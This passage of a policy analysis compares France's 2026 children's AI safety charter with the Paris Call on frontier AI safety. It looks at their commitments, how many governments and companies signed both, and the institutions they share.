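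The gap matters because pre-release approval is the part of child-safety policy that could most easily extend to frontier models. Speakers at the forum asked for a strict rule. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) summarised the message as being that children must never be exposed to untested models. If companies decide when a test is relevant, governments gain no inspectors, procedures or power to delay a release, so they have little to reuse for frontier models.

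### What the signatories promised

The table compares the two November texts. In both, most promises concern methods and information, and governments and companies kept the final decisions for themselves.

| Subject | Children's charter | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies test products before release "where relevant" | Signatories develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models |
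| Outside researchers | Research teams control their conclusions and publish negative results | Developers support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Incident reports | No section is devoted to them | Signatories share information on serious incidents and work towards common categories |
| Money | OpenAI gave $2 million to the coalition's research network | Signatories promised no specific sum |
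| Enforcement | The charter is voluntary | Signatories set no penalties and rely on national authorities |

The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026) gives most of its space to research. It begins with a preamble and common principles, followed by a commitment to independent research, an annex on organising the research programme, and another on evaluation methods and publishing results. This emphasis is sensible because some of the evidence governments cite about children and AI is weak.

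Harm to children is often easier to see than severe AI risks, but officials can exaggerate it too. In an example from Le Courrier de France, the French presidency stated that chatbot use could reduce cognitive faculties by about 55%. The figure comes from a study of 54 adults in Boston, who wrote essays for 20 minutes while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers found a difference of up to 55% between two groups in how information moved between areas of the brain. They did not measure a loss of ability, they tested no children, and they refused to describe the effect as damage.

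OpenAI's $2 million is useful for a few research teams but small for an international programme. Members of the ozone treaty, by comparison, agreed on $695 million for their fund that same month. The charter's rules on independence are probably more useful than the money to people who study severe risks, because they also need to be able to publish results that the company paying them dislikes.

The Paris Call covers more subjects. Its signatories agreed to create a public repository that could hold testing protocols, risk assessments and stress test results. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without retaliation. They also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Developers promised internal governance with clear responsibilities, enough resources and independent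 oversight.

The wording of the Paris Call supports the French group CeSIA's criticism that it lacks force. Stanciuc reported that the Call set no shared limits on risk. Developers promised to support outside evaluation only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could take as permission to continue as before. On incident reports, signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The 2024 Seoul pledge went further by committing companies to hold back models that were too risky.

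The firmest promise in the Paris Call is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but national authorities have to establish or recognise those standards first. Britain signed, and a few weeks later its business secretary rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. This did not breach the Paris Call, which does not oblige governments to set standards. The problem is larger in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based there and signed, but the US government did not, so it has made no promise to oversee them or protect their whistleblowers.

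Vague promises can still be useful. Developers agreed, without the usual qualifier "where appropriate", to build mechanisms for shutting down models during training and internal use. An employee who knows that their company has no such mechanism can now point to its leaders' public promise. Legislators could also copy the wording into law. Even so, most signatories could keep their promises without delaying a launch, revealing a commercial secret or spending much money.

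### How many governments are on both lists

Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands appear on both France's July list of 18 coalition members and Government.nl's list of nine Paris Call signatories. If the 193 members of the United Nations had joined each list at random, each Paris Call signatory would have an 18 in 193 chance of also being in the coalition, and the expected overlap would be about 0.8 states. The actual overlap of four is nearly five times as large. An overlap of four or more would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries.

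Published lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ because governments joined at different times. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the first version, published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, names six states and notes that the text "remains open to new endorsements". The Dutch version from the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Three of the original six states are also in the children's coalition, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The signatories also changed the text slightly. The Canadian version calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the French and Dutch versions add "verification".

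Support for the children's texts has also grown since July. If the coalition's list had included 26 states, chance would give an overlap of about 1.2 with the Paris Call's nine signatories, and four shared names would still be more than three times that. The true overlap could be higher, because some of the other five signatories may have joined the coalition or endorsed its charter since July. In either case, governments that support one text are much more likely than average to support the other.

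The overlap in signatories does not mean that one text caused support for the other. France convened both, so it was certain to be on both lists. Without France, the overlap is three states, compared with about 0.7 expected by chance. More importantly, governments do not sign declarations at random. Rich states with close diplomatic ties, large foreign ministries and an interest in AI sign many of them. If only 40 governments seriously considered signing either text, and all the signatories were among them, chance alone would give an overlap of 18 × 9 ÷ 40, or about four.

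One way to check this is to look at other groups of states. The table uses the Dutch list and counts only countries, so it leaves out the EU, which is itself a member of the safety institutes' network.

| Group | States in the group | Also signed the Paris Call | Expected by chance | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's coalition, July | 18 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| iRAISE, February 2025 | 9 | 2 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
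| NATO | 32 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Safety institutes' network | 9 | 4 | 0.4 | 9.5 |

NATO membership was almost as strongly associated with signing the Paris Call as coalition membership was, although NATO has no role in protecting children from chatbots. The association between the coalition and the Paris Call could therefore come mostly from ordinary diplomatic ties. Members of the institutes' network were about twice as likely to sign as members of the coalition. The numbers are so small that one more signature would change the ratios considerably, but the comparison suggests that earlier work on frontier models predicts signing better than earlier work on child safety does.

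The four shared states are evidence for this explanation because all of them had a link to cooperation on testing advanced models before the children's coalition existed. Canada, France and Japan belong to the institutes' network, and the Netherlands is represented through the European Union. The signatories of the Paris Call also gave the network a role in making evaluations comparable between countries, so they were using an institution that governments had created for frontier AI.

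Finland, Norway and the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call without being on the coalition's July list. They resemble Canada and the Netherlands in wealth and alliances, so their decisions suggest what those two countries would have done without the coalition. The comparison is imperfect because Norway had joined iRAISE and Britain had worked on AI-generated abuse images since 2023. But their signatures show that such states did not need to belong to the coalition to sign.

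Bahrain and Sierra Leone are exceptions to the pattern of rich allies. Neither has a leading frontier developer, so they gave up little by signing the Paris Call, and they gained a place in discussions about a technology that other countries control. Hoffmann thought small states got the most from functional cooperation. Their signatures are welcome, but they are weak evidence of whether a state with a frontier industry would accept limits on it.

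Most governments that joined the children's coalition or signed the Paris Call did not do both. Fourteen of the coalition's 18 members in July did not sign the Paris Call, and 170 UN members did neither. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and there is no sign that either has joined the coalition. American officials took part in both debates, since Bessent joined the session on 9 November and the G7 principles on children needed American agreement. Neither debate led the United States to accept the French text on frontier models.

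### Companies and campaign groups

OpenAI signed both November texts. Anthropic signed the Paris Call and, according to *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (Loupia, 2026), was also due to commit to the children's charter on 10 November. Both companies had joined iRAISE the year before. Google had also joined iRAISE but did not sign the Paris Call. Interest in child safety therefore does not reliably lead a company to sign a text on severe risks.

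Seven companies signed both the Safety by Design principles on child sexual abuse material and the Seoul pledge on severe risks in 2024, which makes them a slightly larger sample. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Because all seven had already made a pledge on severe risks, the four signatures do not show that the child safety pledge made companies more likely to sign.

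A chance calculation like the one for governments would be meaningless for companies, because the result would depend on whether one counted twenty frontier developers or thousands of firms that use AI. The Canadian version of the company list also has ten names, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, while the Dutch version has nine and omits Sakana AI. The omission could reflect a change of mind or a clerical error.

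Some of the Paris Call's signatories have more obvious reasons to work on child safety. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters. Their products are more likely to help someone create a sexual image of a classmate than to help someone create a pathogen. Hugging Face hosts other people's models, including some with their safeguards removed. If these companies developed methods to detect and limit altered models, both child-safety investigators and frontier evaluators could use those methods. The developers that signed the Paris Call acknowledged the risk of safeguards being removed but promised no particular measure against it.

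The campaign groups differ more clearly. Four organisations endorsed the first version of the Paris Call: LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; SaferAI; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French institute of international relations. None is mainly a children's organisation, whereas the coalition brought in UN agencies, educators and child welfare experts. Macron's meetings therefore did not create the kind of alliance that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in the US Senate, where children's advocates and people worried about frontier AI both defended those laws.

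### Shared people, methods and money

Macron and his staff are the clearest link between the two texts. They convened both meetings, chose adjacent dates and invited some of the same companies. Organising the children's coalition could have helped them reach executives and foreign ministries for the Paris Call. But France had hosted the AI summit in February 2025 and already had those contacts. Macron may also have pursued the two causes without either helping the other, as Hawley and Blumenthal did in the US Senate.

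Chappaz is a more specific candidate. She was due to speak about young people at OpenAI's event in June, and France sent its AI ambassador to the coalition's launch in July. If she or her staff also negotiated the Paris Call, they may have used relationships from the work on children. An advocate would have to show what those relationships changed, such as a company that signed because of them or whose lawyers accepted a clause more quickly. Showing that the same ambassador worked on both subjects would not be enough, since an ambassador for AI would be expected to do that.

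The Paris Peace Forum is the closest thing the children's coalition and the Paris Call have to a shared organisation. It led iRAISE, organised the June event on children, published the children's charter and held its annual conference on the two days when Macron obtained both texts. It could become a joint secretariat that arranges meetings, keeps records and reminds signatories of their promises. For now, its long-term role is with the children's coalition. The Paris Call's signatories created no secretariat, and the working session on frontier models was the Élysée's.

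The two texts have similar rules on publication. The coalition's researchers will publish negative and inconclusive results, and the Paris Call's signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Most scientists would have suggested such rules independently, though one group could have borrowed the idea from the other.

The Paris Call's list of predecessors is evidence against the idea that it grew out of cooperation on child safety. The Élysée's version lists Evian; the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023 to agree on conduct for developers of advanced AI; the Seoul commitments; and two steps from September 2026, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. It omits the children's coalition, which France had helped to launch only four months earlier. Diplomats leave things out of such lists for many reasons, but mentioning the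 coalition would have had no drawback for them and would have publicized a French success.

OpenAI's $2 million did not fund work on severe AI risks either, since it went to research on children. Evaluators of frontier AI models could still copy the agreements those researchers made with developers, as the fictional states of Norvia and Estmark copied their laboratory's contract.

The public repository is another opportunity for cooperation. Contributors could add a protocol for simulating a vulnerable teenager, since the Paris Call does not limit testing methods to weapons or loss of control. Evaluators who study whether models manipulate users might adapt that protocol. The signatories have so far agreed only to create the repository, and have not said who will run it, pay for it or decide what is too sensitive to publish.
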